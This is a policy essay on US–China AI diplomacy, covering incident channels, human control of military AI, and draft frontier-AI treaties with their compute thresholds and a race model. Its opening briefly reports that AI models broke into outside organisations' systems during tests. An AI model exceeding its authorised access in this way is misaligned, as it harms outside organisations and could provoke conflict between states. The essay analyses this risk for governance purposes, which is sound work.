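Firm rules can remove a danger to relations between states if it starts with a company's own mistake. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI have already broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. If one of them got into a Chinese military network, Beijing might take it for an American attack. Proper controls on testing would prevent this, and no government would have to promise anything. The other cases are harder:

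| Risk | What firm rules can do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A company's model accidentally hacks a foreign government | Remove it, if the controls work | The company causes the danger |
| A foreign state steals model weights | Reduce it | The company controls its security, but the state decides whether and how hard to try |
| A state uses a commercial AI service for hacking | Reduce it | The company can close accounts, but the state can run another model itself |
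| A company's rapid progress alarms a rival government | Reduce it, if the rule limits speed | The government may still fear secret work or companies outside the rule |
| One government learns of a dangerous discovery before its rivals | Very little | The company has to tell somebody, and any choice favours some states |
| Governments use AI for war and espionage, restrict exports or build their own AI | Almost nothing | Governments make these decisions, and can look for another supplier if a company refuses |

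Rules for firms could probably reduce the risk of losing control of AI more than any other danger of a race between states, because companies build the systems and know the most about them. But that risk also depends on how long governments let companies take to develop the systems. A government that is afraid of losing to a rival can weaken a safety law, press a company to hurry or build the system itself, and rules for companies can't reduce that fear.

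## Informal agreements between governments

A government's fear of losing to a rival depends on what it expects the rival to do, so the rival can do more than any company to reduce that fear. The quickest way to try is through an informal agreement, which is not legally binding. The United States and China have so far made only informal agreements about AI.

### Why governments make promises that do not bind them

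The political scientist Charles Lipson explained why governments use informal agreements in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991). Informal agreements can take effect as soon as leaders agree, whereas a US president normally needs two thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. Leaders can also keep them secret. In 1962 John F. Kennedy ended the Cuban missile crisis partly by privately promising to remove American missiles from Turkey, a promise that would have been much harder to make in a treaty. Governments can also easily revise an informal agreement when circumstances change, or abandon it without formally withdrawing.

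But informal agreements are somewhat less credible than treaties. A government damages its reputation more by breaking a treaty than by breaking an informal promise, because it made the treaty publicly and in the most serious form available. Ratification also shows that a promise has support beyond the leader who made it. An informal promise may last only as long as the leader who made it stays in office and interested.

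*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) measures the strength of an agreement by whether it is legally binding, how precise it is, and whether it gives an outside body the power to interpret and apply it. Hard law is strong in all three respects, and soft law is weaker in at least one. An informal agreement can therefore be more precise than a treaty, which can be so vague that no government could break it.

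Abbott and Snidal think soft law is often the better choice when governments don't know how a problem will develop. A government that can't predict what AI models will do in two years may refuse a permanent limit but agree to try one it can change. However, Abbott and Snidal also expect governments to want harder law when cheating would bring large gains and be hard to detect. A promise to slow AI development would have both problems, so an informal agreement suits it badly.

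### The nuclear reductions of 1991

The most successful informal arms reductions began on 27 September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush announced in a televised speech that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, more than 2,000 artillery shells and missile warheads. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take bombers off alert. Bush asked Moscow to do the same, but did not make any of these steps conditional on a Soviet promise.

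Mikhail Gorbachev answered eight days later, promising that the Soviet Union would destroy its nuclear artillery shells, short-range missile warheads and nuclear mines, and remove short-range nuclear weapons from its ships and multipurpose submarines. Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended these promises in January 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

Bush's officials had put the plan together in about three weeks, whereas the START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons took nine years to negotiate and over three more to enter into force. They hurried because a failed coup in Moscow in August had raised the fear that someone might steal Soviet warheads or that the republics breaking away would keep them. By May 1992 the short-range warheads were back in Russia, long before negotiators could have finished a treaty.

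But the promises included no inspections. Each country could see some of the other's changes, such as units giving up their nuclear role, but satellites couldn't count artillery shells in a bunker or show whether a warhead removed from a ship had gone to a dismantling plant or a warehouse. Outside estimates of the Soviet short-range arsenal in 1991 differed by thousands of warheads, so even an accurate count of destroyed warheads would not have shown how many were left. In the 2000s American officials complained that Russia had not fully kept its promises, but the two countries had no agreed procedure for settling the question.

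The reductions worked without checks mainly because both governments wanted to make them anyway. After German reunification, the United States had little use for nuclear artillery in Germany, where it would have exploded on an ally's territory. Moscow wanted to get its warheads out of unstable republics. Neither would have gained much by cheating, and both kept thousands of long-range weapons in case the other did.

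AI companies and governments could copy this method for things they would gladly give up if their rivals did too, and perhaps even if their rivals didn't. Using it to slow AI development would be much riskier. A country that trusted a speech and slowed down would give up something it valued, and might find out too late that its rival had carried on in secret.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

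American and Chinese officials first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, but the talks soon stalled. Two years later, during Donald Trump's visit to Beijing, the two countries' leaders agreed to start talks on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

On 20 September 2026, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the discussion left out American controls on chip exports. China's commerce ministry described an exchange during the same round of trade talks as the two countries' first dialogue on AI (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026), which explains why both governments called the November meeting the "next"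 exchange.

The leaders approved the plan at the White House a few days later, and each government published its own version. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
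| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

The White House said China had agreed to use the American term. The difference in terms is probably harmless as long as both governments mean AI in general, but it could cause trouble if one later argued that the channel covers only the most advanced systems.

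A bigger problem is that neither government has publicly defined an incident. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, but the White House's announcement did not include that criterion, as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Berkowitz adds that it is unclear what kind of notice each side would give the other. By mid-November, the governments also had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

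These gaps would matter in practice. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December may not count as an incident, because no model had escaped or attacked anyone. But the Chinese government would have wanted to hear about them early.

An informal agreement doesn't have to be this vague. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a binding agreement to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war, which listed the events that required immediate notice. They included an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, and unidentified objects on missile warning systems, if these could create a risk of nuclear war. Washington and Beijing could draw up a similar list for AI without making it binding. Abbott and Snidal's three tests show the difference:

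| Agreement | Legally binding? | How precise? | Outside body to interpret it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, 1971 | Yes | Lists the events that require notice | No |
| US and Soviet nuclear reductions, 1991 | No | Name the types of weapon | No |
| US–China incident channel, 2026 | No | No public definition of an incident | No |

Bessent described more ambitious plans in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that future talks might also cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to terrorists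 and other non-state groups. These are sensible subjects to begin with because either development would harm both governments. The channel was not yet complete, since Bessent said the countries "are establishing" it, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and talked about AI. Bessent had said that their meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count it as the exchange. But the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a session of the dialogue, a list of incidents or a working channel. Officials could also have met without announcing it.

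The American and Chinese leaders agreed in Shenzhen to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but not a specific definition of it. Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the new restrictions as one of several threats to a fragile détente. Leaving chips out of the talks probably made the September agreement easier to reach, but it meant the talks did not cover the American policy that most directly holds back Chinese AI.

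### How an incident channel could prevent a war

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly messages travelled between them. During the Six-Day War in June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the planes were only going to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the war.

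An AI incident could easily cause a similar misunderstanding, because the victim of an intrusion can't immediately tell an accident from an attack. Suppose Chinese officials find an American AI agent in a military network and think the two explanations equally likely. They also believe Washington would send a warning after 80 percent of accidents and, as a cover story, after 20 percent of attacks. A warning would then lower their estimate of the chance of an attack from 50 to 20 percent, while the lack of one would raise it to 80 percent.

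A channel can also make silence more alarming, as this example with invented numbers shows. Washington might be silent only because the company hadn't noticed the intrusion or hadn't told anyone. The 72 hours that New York's new law will allow for such reports are reasonable for a regulator but far too long in a military crisis. A channel between governments therefore depends on fast reporting by firms.

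A warning would also be more convincing if it helped the other side. If the Americans told China which accounts the agent was using and how to shut it out, they would give up access that a real attacker would want to keep. Intelligence agencies may resist sharing these details because they could also reveal how American systems work.

A crisis channel also works only if someone answers. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, and American diplomats spent hours trying to reach anyone in authority in Beijing. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. Chinese officials have sometimes suspended military contacts to show displeasure, so they might cut off an AI channel when it was needed most. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) address this problem in the title of their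 paper, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. Using the channel regularly for minor incidents would make it more normal to pick up the phone in a serious one.

The channel deals with one way a race could lead to war, but it does not directly slow the race. Neither government has promised to delay a model, limit its computing power or wait for the other. In Gan's terms, a hotline changes neither the prize for arriving first nor how much safety a month's delay would add.

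The hotline could still indirectly affect the speed of AI development. If Chinese and American officials both heard about serious failures, they might become more willing to slow down. Former US officials have also argued that AI safety talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). That insight could reduce exaggerated fears of China's progress. But if Chinese officials think the Americans mainly want to learn about their weaknesses, they have good reason to say very little. Leaders who trust the hotline might also take more risks because they expect to be able to explain an accident.

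### Human control of nuclear and military decisions

The United States and China reached their first agreement on military AI in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru. The White House said the two leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to ...", as quoted in *Biden and Xi agree humans, not AI, should decide on nuclear weapon use*. China's account of the meeting included the same commitment. China had previously resisted declaring this publicly, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*.

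Neither country is known to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch, so in one respect this promise was easy to make. It is still useful to have on record, because if a future leader wanted to automate the decision out of fear of a surprise attack, officials could point out that doing so would break the promise and might lead the other side to automate too.

The 2024 promise doesn't, however, limit the use of AI to produce a warning of attack, recommend a response or shorten the time a person has to think. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistakenly reported that American missiles were on their way, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. The promise would keep a person in Petrov's position, but a president with five minutes to decide may in practice follow a recommendation that an AI system reports with high confidence.

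The understanding of November 2026 is broader and much less certain. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) also quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

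A rule about "any" military decision would cover the automatic guns that navies use against incoming missiles, which can fire faster than a person could approve each shot. A rule about "major" actions could exempt those guns, but it might also exempt a swarm of small drones that choose their own targets. "Involved" is also unclear, since a commander who switches a weapon to automatic in the morning has arguably been involved in everything it does that day.

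China's account of the meeting does not confirm Bessent's version. Xinhua reported that Xi called for the two countries to work together on AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but its report doesn't mention military decisions. Governments often emphasise different parts of a conversation, so the omission may mean little, but it makes the 2026 understanding weaker evidence of a shared commitment than the sentence both governments published in 2024. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Checking compliance would also be very hard, since a drone may look the same from outside whether a person or a program chooses its targets.

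### Declarations and talks among many states

In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. The declaration recognised that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm and that many of the risks needed international cooperation, but it set no limits and created no duties.

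Its main results came later, in the form of a shared scientific assessment and promises by firms. The summit commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report*, and the next summit, in Seoul, produced the companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The agreement did not lead to steady progress towards stronger promises by states. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration.

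Britain began another attempt on 30 November 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would seek during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes four subjects: human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The US–China channel lacks an accepted idea of what to report, and common disclosure rules could help supply one if governments agreed on them. But the compact is only a proposal, and Stan reports that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

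After 13 years of talks on autonomous weapons, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to draft them. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that the governments left open whether the rules would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

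Postponing the question of legal force let drafting begin after 13 years, which is an achievement, but negotiators will now discuss definitions without knowing whether these will appear in a political declaration or a treaty. A government might accept a broad definition of an autonomous weapon in a declaration but contest the same definition in a treaty.

### Whether informal steps lead to binding rules

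Some analysts see these modest steps as a beginning. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) suggests that limited common ground could lead to deeper diplomatic ties, though the experts in the article thought substantial cooperation unlikely soon. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in global competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult. An article from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) called the long-term prospects for US–China cooperation on AI promising and said the May summit had helped move the subject into a more pragmatic strategic dialogue. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were more cautious and considered the promise of the new channels uncertain.

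An informal agreement can fail to change how a government behaves and still help produce a binding one. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published non-binding guidelines on telling other countries about nuclear accidents. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government did not warn its neighbours, and the world learned that something was wrong only after a Swedish power plant detected the radiation. Negotiators then used the guidelines as the starting text for a binding convention on early notification, which governments adopted that September and the Soviet Union signed.

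The reductions of 1991, by contrast, solved the most urgent problem so quickly that governments had less reason to negotiate a treaty. No US–Russian treaty has ever limited the short-range warheads that the reductions covered. Both countries might have been safer with one, especially after relations worsened, but insisting on a treaty in 1991 could easily have left thousands of warheads scattered across the collapsing Soviet Union.

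The outcome of the US–China channel is uncertain, and the two governments want different things from it. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, wants them to "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Asked whether the dialogue would be enough for global governance, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China wanted the UN to remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). By contrast, Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, as writing that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

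For the Trump administration, the dialogue is partly an alternative to binding international rules. China's support for such rules is hard to test because Beijing has not said which limits on its own frontier AI it would accept. Talks could still produce definitions, contacts and a record of kept promises that a later administration might use. A serious accident might make both governments want a treaty quickly, as Chernobyl did. They would reach one sooner if their officials had already agreed on what counts as an incident.

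## Treaties to limit or regulate frontier AI

A treaty takes more steps than a joint statement. Negotiators agree on a text and governments sign it, but a signature usually commits a government only to consider ratifying the treaty and not to undermine it in the meantime. Ratification binds the country. A treaty between the United States and China would need approval from the US Senate and from the Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress, which decides on important treaties. The treaty enters into force once enough countries have ratified it.

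Because a treaty is legally binding, a breach gives the other parties more ways to respond. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets them suspend or end their own obligations after a serious breach. A treaty can also settle in advance who investigates a complaint, how quickly the accused country must answer and how a member can leave. The United States and China have published no such procedures for their AI incident channel. If they had them, even without a court to enforce them, each country would find out sooner, and with less room for argument, that the other had stopped cooperating.

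### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened a treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature in September 2024. Eunews (2024) listed the United States, Britain, Israel and the EU among the first signatories. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories by mid-June 2026, not including China.

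Ratification has been slower. According to the Council of Europe, the convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists ratification by the EU in May 2026, 20 months after signing, but none by Canada, Japan, Israel or Iceland by late June. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards the three.

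The convention's purpose is to make the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Countries have to apply it to public authorities and to companies acting on those authorities' behalf. For other companies, each country can either apply the same principles or deal with the risks in another way. The EU made a declaration on this point when it ratified the convention, according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

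Countries do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although these activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention excludes national defence entirely, along with most research on systems that are not yet available for use. A military AI project, an intelligence agency's hacking model and a company's unreleased frontier model could therefore all fall outside most of its duties. The convention may protect people from misuse of AI by their own governments, but it does very little about the security dilemma.

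### Three designs for a frontier AI treaty

Researchers have drafted treaties that deal directly with frontier AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty that would let companies keep developing powerful models unless public examiners found the risk unacceptable.

A much stricter draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) goes through the agreement's fifteen articles.

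*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes two measures modelled on the nuclear regime. An International AI Agency would set safety standards and monitor compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material. A Secure Chips Agreement would deny the best AI chips to countries that did not meet the standards, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) restricts nuclear exports.

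| | Scholefield and colleagues | Scher and colleagues | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Parties** | Must include the United States and China | The United States and China first, then as many countries as possible | The United States and its allies, probably without China |
| **Trigger** | Training a model with more computing power than a threshold set by national AI safety institutes | Training with more than 10²² operations (monitored) or 10²⁴ (banned), or owning more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent | Training above a threshold, around 10²⁶ operations in 2024, or importing many of the most advanced chips |
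| **Obligation** | Let public institutes examine models during development, and pause any that pose an unacceptable risk | Ban large training runs, move chips into monitored facilities and restrict some research | Regulate frontier developers to the agency's standards, and export advanced chips only to countries that do the same |
| **Enforcement** | Each state acts against its own developers, possibly with international inspections | More monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attack | Loss of access to advanced chips |

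The conditional treaty requires the least of governments that want AI development to continue, and it would ideally cover military models too. Its weak point is the safety examination. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's AI safety institute as saying that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. The institutes would have to be convinced that a model was safe enough, so a doubtful result should count against the developer. Secrecy may also prevent the institutes from examining foreign models in depth. An American institute would then clear American models and a Chinese institute would clear Chinese ones, so each government would have to trust the other's examiners about the models that worried it most.

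MIRI's draft treaty leaves less to judgement by banning training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2×10²⁵ operations to train, or 20 times that limit. People could keep using such models, but nobody could train new ones. Runs below the limit but above a second, lower threshold would still need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.

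A country accused of cheating by another would have five days to respond. An Executive Council, initially only the United States and China, could then arbitrate and order penalties. Because the council acts by unanimous consent, it seems unable to rule against either country without that country's vote. The procedure would work better against a smaller state, but enforcement between the two main rivals would still depend on what each was prepared to do to the other.

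Belfield's agency would promote frontier AI as well as make it safer. The plan relies on the chip industry being very concentrated, with only one to three companies able to carry out many of the steps in making an advanced chip. Chips also go out of date quickly, so a country with a stockpile would still need to buy more. This dependence gives countries that import many chips, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, a strong reason to regulate their developers.

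It would do less about the rivalry with China. Belfield doubts that China would join the agency, because the United States worries about espionage and China is angry about export controls. China might also see the chip agreement as hostile, although Belfield points out that it would at least offer a way to earn access to chips. The agreement also needs Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, but few governments recognise Taiwan as a state that can sign treaties. Of the three designs, only the two that include China would create a common rule for both rivals.

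### How computing thresholds work and why they wear out

All three designs use training compute, the total number of calculations needed to train a model, to decide which models the rules cover. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word in the training data). A model with 80 billion parameters trained on two trillion tokens would need 6 × 80 billion × 2 trillion operations, or 9.6×10²³, just under MIRI's limit.

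More compute tends to produce a more capable model, so a compute threshold can serve as a first filter for danger. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, but may discover what the model can do only afterwards. Chips are also physical objects, so inspectors can count them.

Nobody knows at what level of computation the danger begins, though. Scholefield and colleagues found thresholds in proposals and laws ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁶ operations, a 100,000-fold difference.

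Better algorithms undermine any fixed limit on compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer would need about 1/240 as much after five years, so a limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 4×10²¹ to hold ability constant.

The limit on chips would have to fall as well. MIRI's limit of 16 chips would drop to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. After four years it would be a fifth of an H100, which a good home computer can match, and no government could inspect every home. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of compute by itself.

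This is why MIRI's draft also restricts research on more efficient training methods and chips. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but think the limits would fail without them. They hope to keep the ban narrow, with exceptions for uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden work. Restricting research makes sense if the aim is to hold AI capabilities still for decades, but many more people would oppose a treaty that limits what scientists may study than one that covers only industrial machinery.

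Belfield expects the threshold to rise as the largest models grow, so that it always covers only a few rich companies. Scher and colleagues want to stop anyone from reaching a fixed level of danger, so their threshold has to fall as that level becomes easier to reach. If governments promised only to "update" a treaty's threshold, they would postpone the most important disagreement, which is whether to raise or lower it.

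### Leaving a treaty and relaxing its limits

Governments are more likely to accept a limit if they know how it might end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed earlier treaties and found none that set out the conditions under which it would have achieved its purpose and could lapse. Their exit clauses mostly deal with a member that wants to leave early:

| Treaty | Notice a member must give | What happened |
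|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Three months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, which many members do not recognise |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Six months | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| New START, 2010 | Three months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026 |
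| Paris Agreement, 2015 | One year | The United States has left twice |

(Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its tenth article requires three.)

A treaty without an exit clause would not necessarily keep its members in. Under the Vienna Convention, a country can't normally leave such a treaty unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. But a country can sometimes argue that it may leave because circumstances have changed fundamentally. Finke thinks a likely case would be a non-member gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members.

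Finke wants any condition for relaxing the limits because AI has become safer to track the real danger, leave governments some freedom, be easy to verify and have worked before, in that order of importance. No candidate does well on all four. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it doesn't measure safety, and developers could spend the last year preparing to race. A long period without AI accidents might only show that the restricted models were safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident on purpose. Progress in safety research tracks the danger most closely, but experts don't agree on how much would be enough.

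Finke therefore recommends that governments impose the limits first and work out the conditions for relaxing them later. A new organisation would have five years to propose these conditions. If the parties did not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

A member could also leave after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke bases this figure on a hypothetical country outside the treaty that has just acquired enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit and begins to build a data centre for them. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free of the limit by the time the outsider could start training.

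This reasoning depends on how high the limit is. Finke assumes a limit roughly equal to what one large American data centre contributes to a current frontier model. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations is far lower. By a rough calculation, 1,000 H100 chips running at half their top speed would reach it in less than two weeks. The chips would cost about $30 million and could fit into an existing building. Under such a limit, four months would be much too long to protect members from an outsider.

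A short notice period also makes it easier for a member to leave and build superintelligence itself. MIRI would require 12 months' notice, during which the other members could make sure that the departing country did not keep the means to do so. This would protect the remaining members, but a great power is unlikely to give up its chips when it leaves. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, so bringing in more countries at the start might strengthen the treaty more than any choice of notice period.

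### Why rivals might sign

A treaty could offer most countries a simple reward, such as access to chips, a share of AI's benefits or permission to trade with the other members. Scholefield and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects. Treaties on trade and finance did better, as did those with means of enforcement, which supports using trade as a reward. But the United States already has the best chips and China is trying to make its own, so those two would need a stronger reason to give up a race.

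*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that fear of losing control of superintelligence could be enough to keep even purely self-interested governments from racing to build it. In the paper's model, two states each decide once whether to race or to pause and take every precaution. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control, which would be a catastrophe for both.

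| Symbol | Meaning | Value in this example |
|---|---|---|
| C | How bad a catastrophe would be, if a safe victory is worth 1 | Depends on what each government believes |
| W | The winner's advantage, so that losing safely is worth 1−W | 1 (winner takes all) |
| s | The chance that a racing winner keeps control | 0.85 |
| σ (sigma) | Uncertainty about the technology, which makes speed less decisive | 0.1 |
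| B | The boost from racing, equal to (1−s)/σ | 1.5 |
| P | A state's chance of winning if both make the same choice | 0.5 (evenly matched) |

A state whose rival pauses will also want to pause if

C ≥ W/(1−s) × (1−e^(−B)) × (1−P) − 1

A state whose rival races will want to pause only if

C ≥ sW/(1−s) × (e^B−1) × (1−P) − 1

With these numbers, the first cutoff is 1.59 and the second is 8.86. If both states have agreed to pause, each has a 50 percent chance of winning safely. A state that breaks the agreement raises its own chance to about 70 percent but also creates a 12 percent chance of catastrophe. Breaking the agreement is a bad gamble if catastrophe is more than 1.59 times as bad as victory is good.

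Pausing achieves much less if the rival is already racing. Pausing then cuts the state's chance of a safe victory from 42.5 to 18 percent, but lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15 to about 12 percent. A government would pause alone only if it considered catastrophe nearly nine times as bad as victory is good.

A treaty would therefore make the most difference between the two cutoffs, where each state is willing to pause if it expects the other to. Below 1.59 neither would keep the agreement, and above 8.86 neither would need one. Roussel and colleagues call the middle range a world of "Trust". The range changes if one state is ahead:

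| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Both race | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C below 1.59 | C from 1.59 to 8.86 | C above 8.86 |
| 73% | C below 2.79 | C from 2.79 to 4.31 | C above 4.31 |
| 95% | Never (below 3.93, the leader pauses and the follower races) | Never | C above 3.93 |

The state that is behind is harder to persuade, because it has more to gain by racing while the leader waits. If China is behind, an agreement depends more on what Chinese leaders believe about losing control of AI than on what American leaders believe. Roussel and colleagues show that concern about AI has grown, but they rely mostly on Western open letters, American polls and government measures from 2023 and 2024. China did sign the Bletchley Declaration, but that is weak evidence that its leaders would give up a chance of winning.

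A pause is also easier to sustain if states believe that losing would be less terrible. With W at 0.7, evenly matched states could sustain one from C = 0.81. More uncertainty about the technology helps too, because a state that cuts corners is less sure of winning. With σ at 0.2 and W back at 1, a mutual pause becomes possible at C = 0.76, and above C = 2.16 both states would pause even without any trust.

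The model understates the drawbacks of a pause. It assumes that two states that pause will still get safe superintelligence eventually and lose nothing from the delay, whereas a halt like the one MIRI proposes could postpone the benefits for decades. The model also gives each state only one decision, so neither can join a pause and secretly leave it later. Roussel and colleagues accept that self-interest alone would not make a moratorium practical, since governments would still need a way to check on each other, but they show that racing is not always in a state's self-interest.

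### Objections to a treaty

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up the American lead, because Chinese developers could catch up to the common limit and the United States couldn't go beyond it. They reply that the lead is short and that nobody can safely use the AI that the race would produce. If the United States paused alone, they think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, while an agreement would at least stop both. The strength of this reply depends on how likely one thinks loss of control is. Roussel and colleagues' model can't settle the matter, because it assumes that the leader's advantage would survive the pause, and the objection is that it wouldn't. Belfield's plan would preserve more of the lead, so China would probably like it least.

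Treaty talks may also be too slow. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall almost 20,000-fold in the nine years that the START treaty took to negotiate. The IAEA took 13 years after its founding to agree on its inspection model, according to Belfield. Some of the researchers whom Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would therefore rather strengthen existing institutions and non-binding agreements.

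But governments can act quickly when they want to. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks, and it was in force by October. They knew the subject well after years of failing to agree on a complete ban, and they settled for banning the tests that were easiest to detect from abroad. This supports the decision by Scher and colleagues to write a full draft before anyone has asked for one.

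MIRI also describes a gradual path that starts with a joint promise not to attack critical infrastructure, moves to communication channels and advance notice of large training runs, and ends with negotiated limits. The American and Chinese governments have agreed to set up a channel but have not promised each other notice of training runs. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for the final agreement does not yet exist.

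A treaty written quickly might lock in a mistake. In 2024 a threshold of 10²⁶ operations seemed a sensible way to identify the most capable models. A few months later DeepSeek released R1, which nearly matched the best American models of the time using about 4×10²⁴ operations, one twenty-fifth of the threshold. A treaty using that threshold would not have covered R1.

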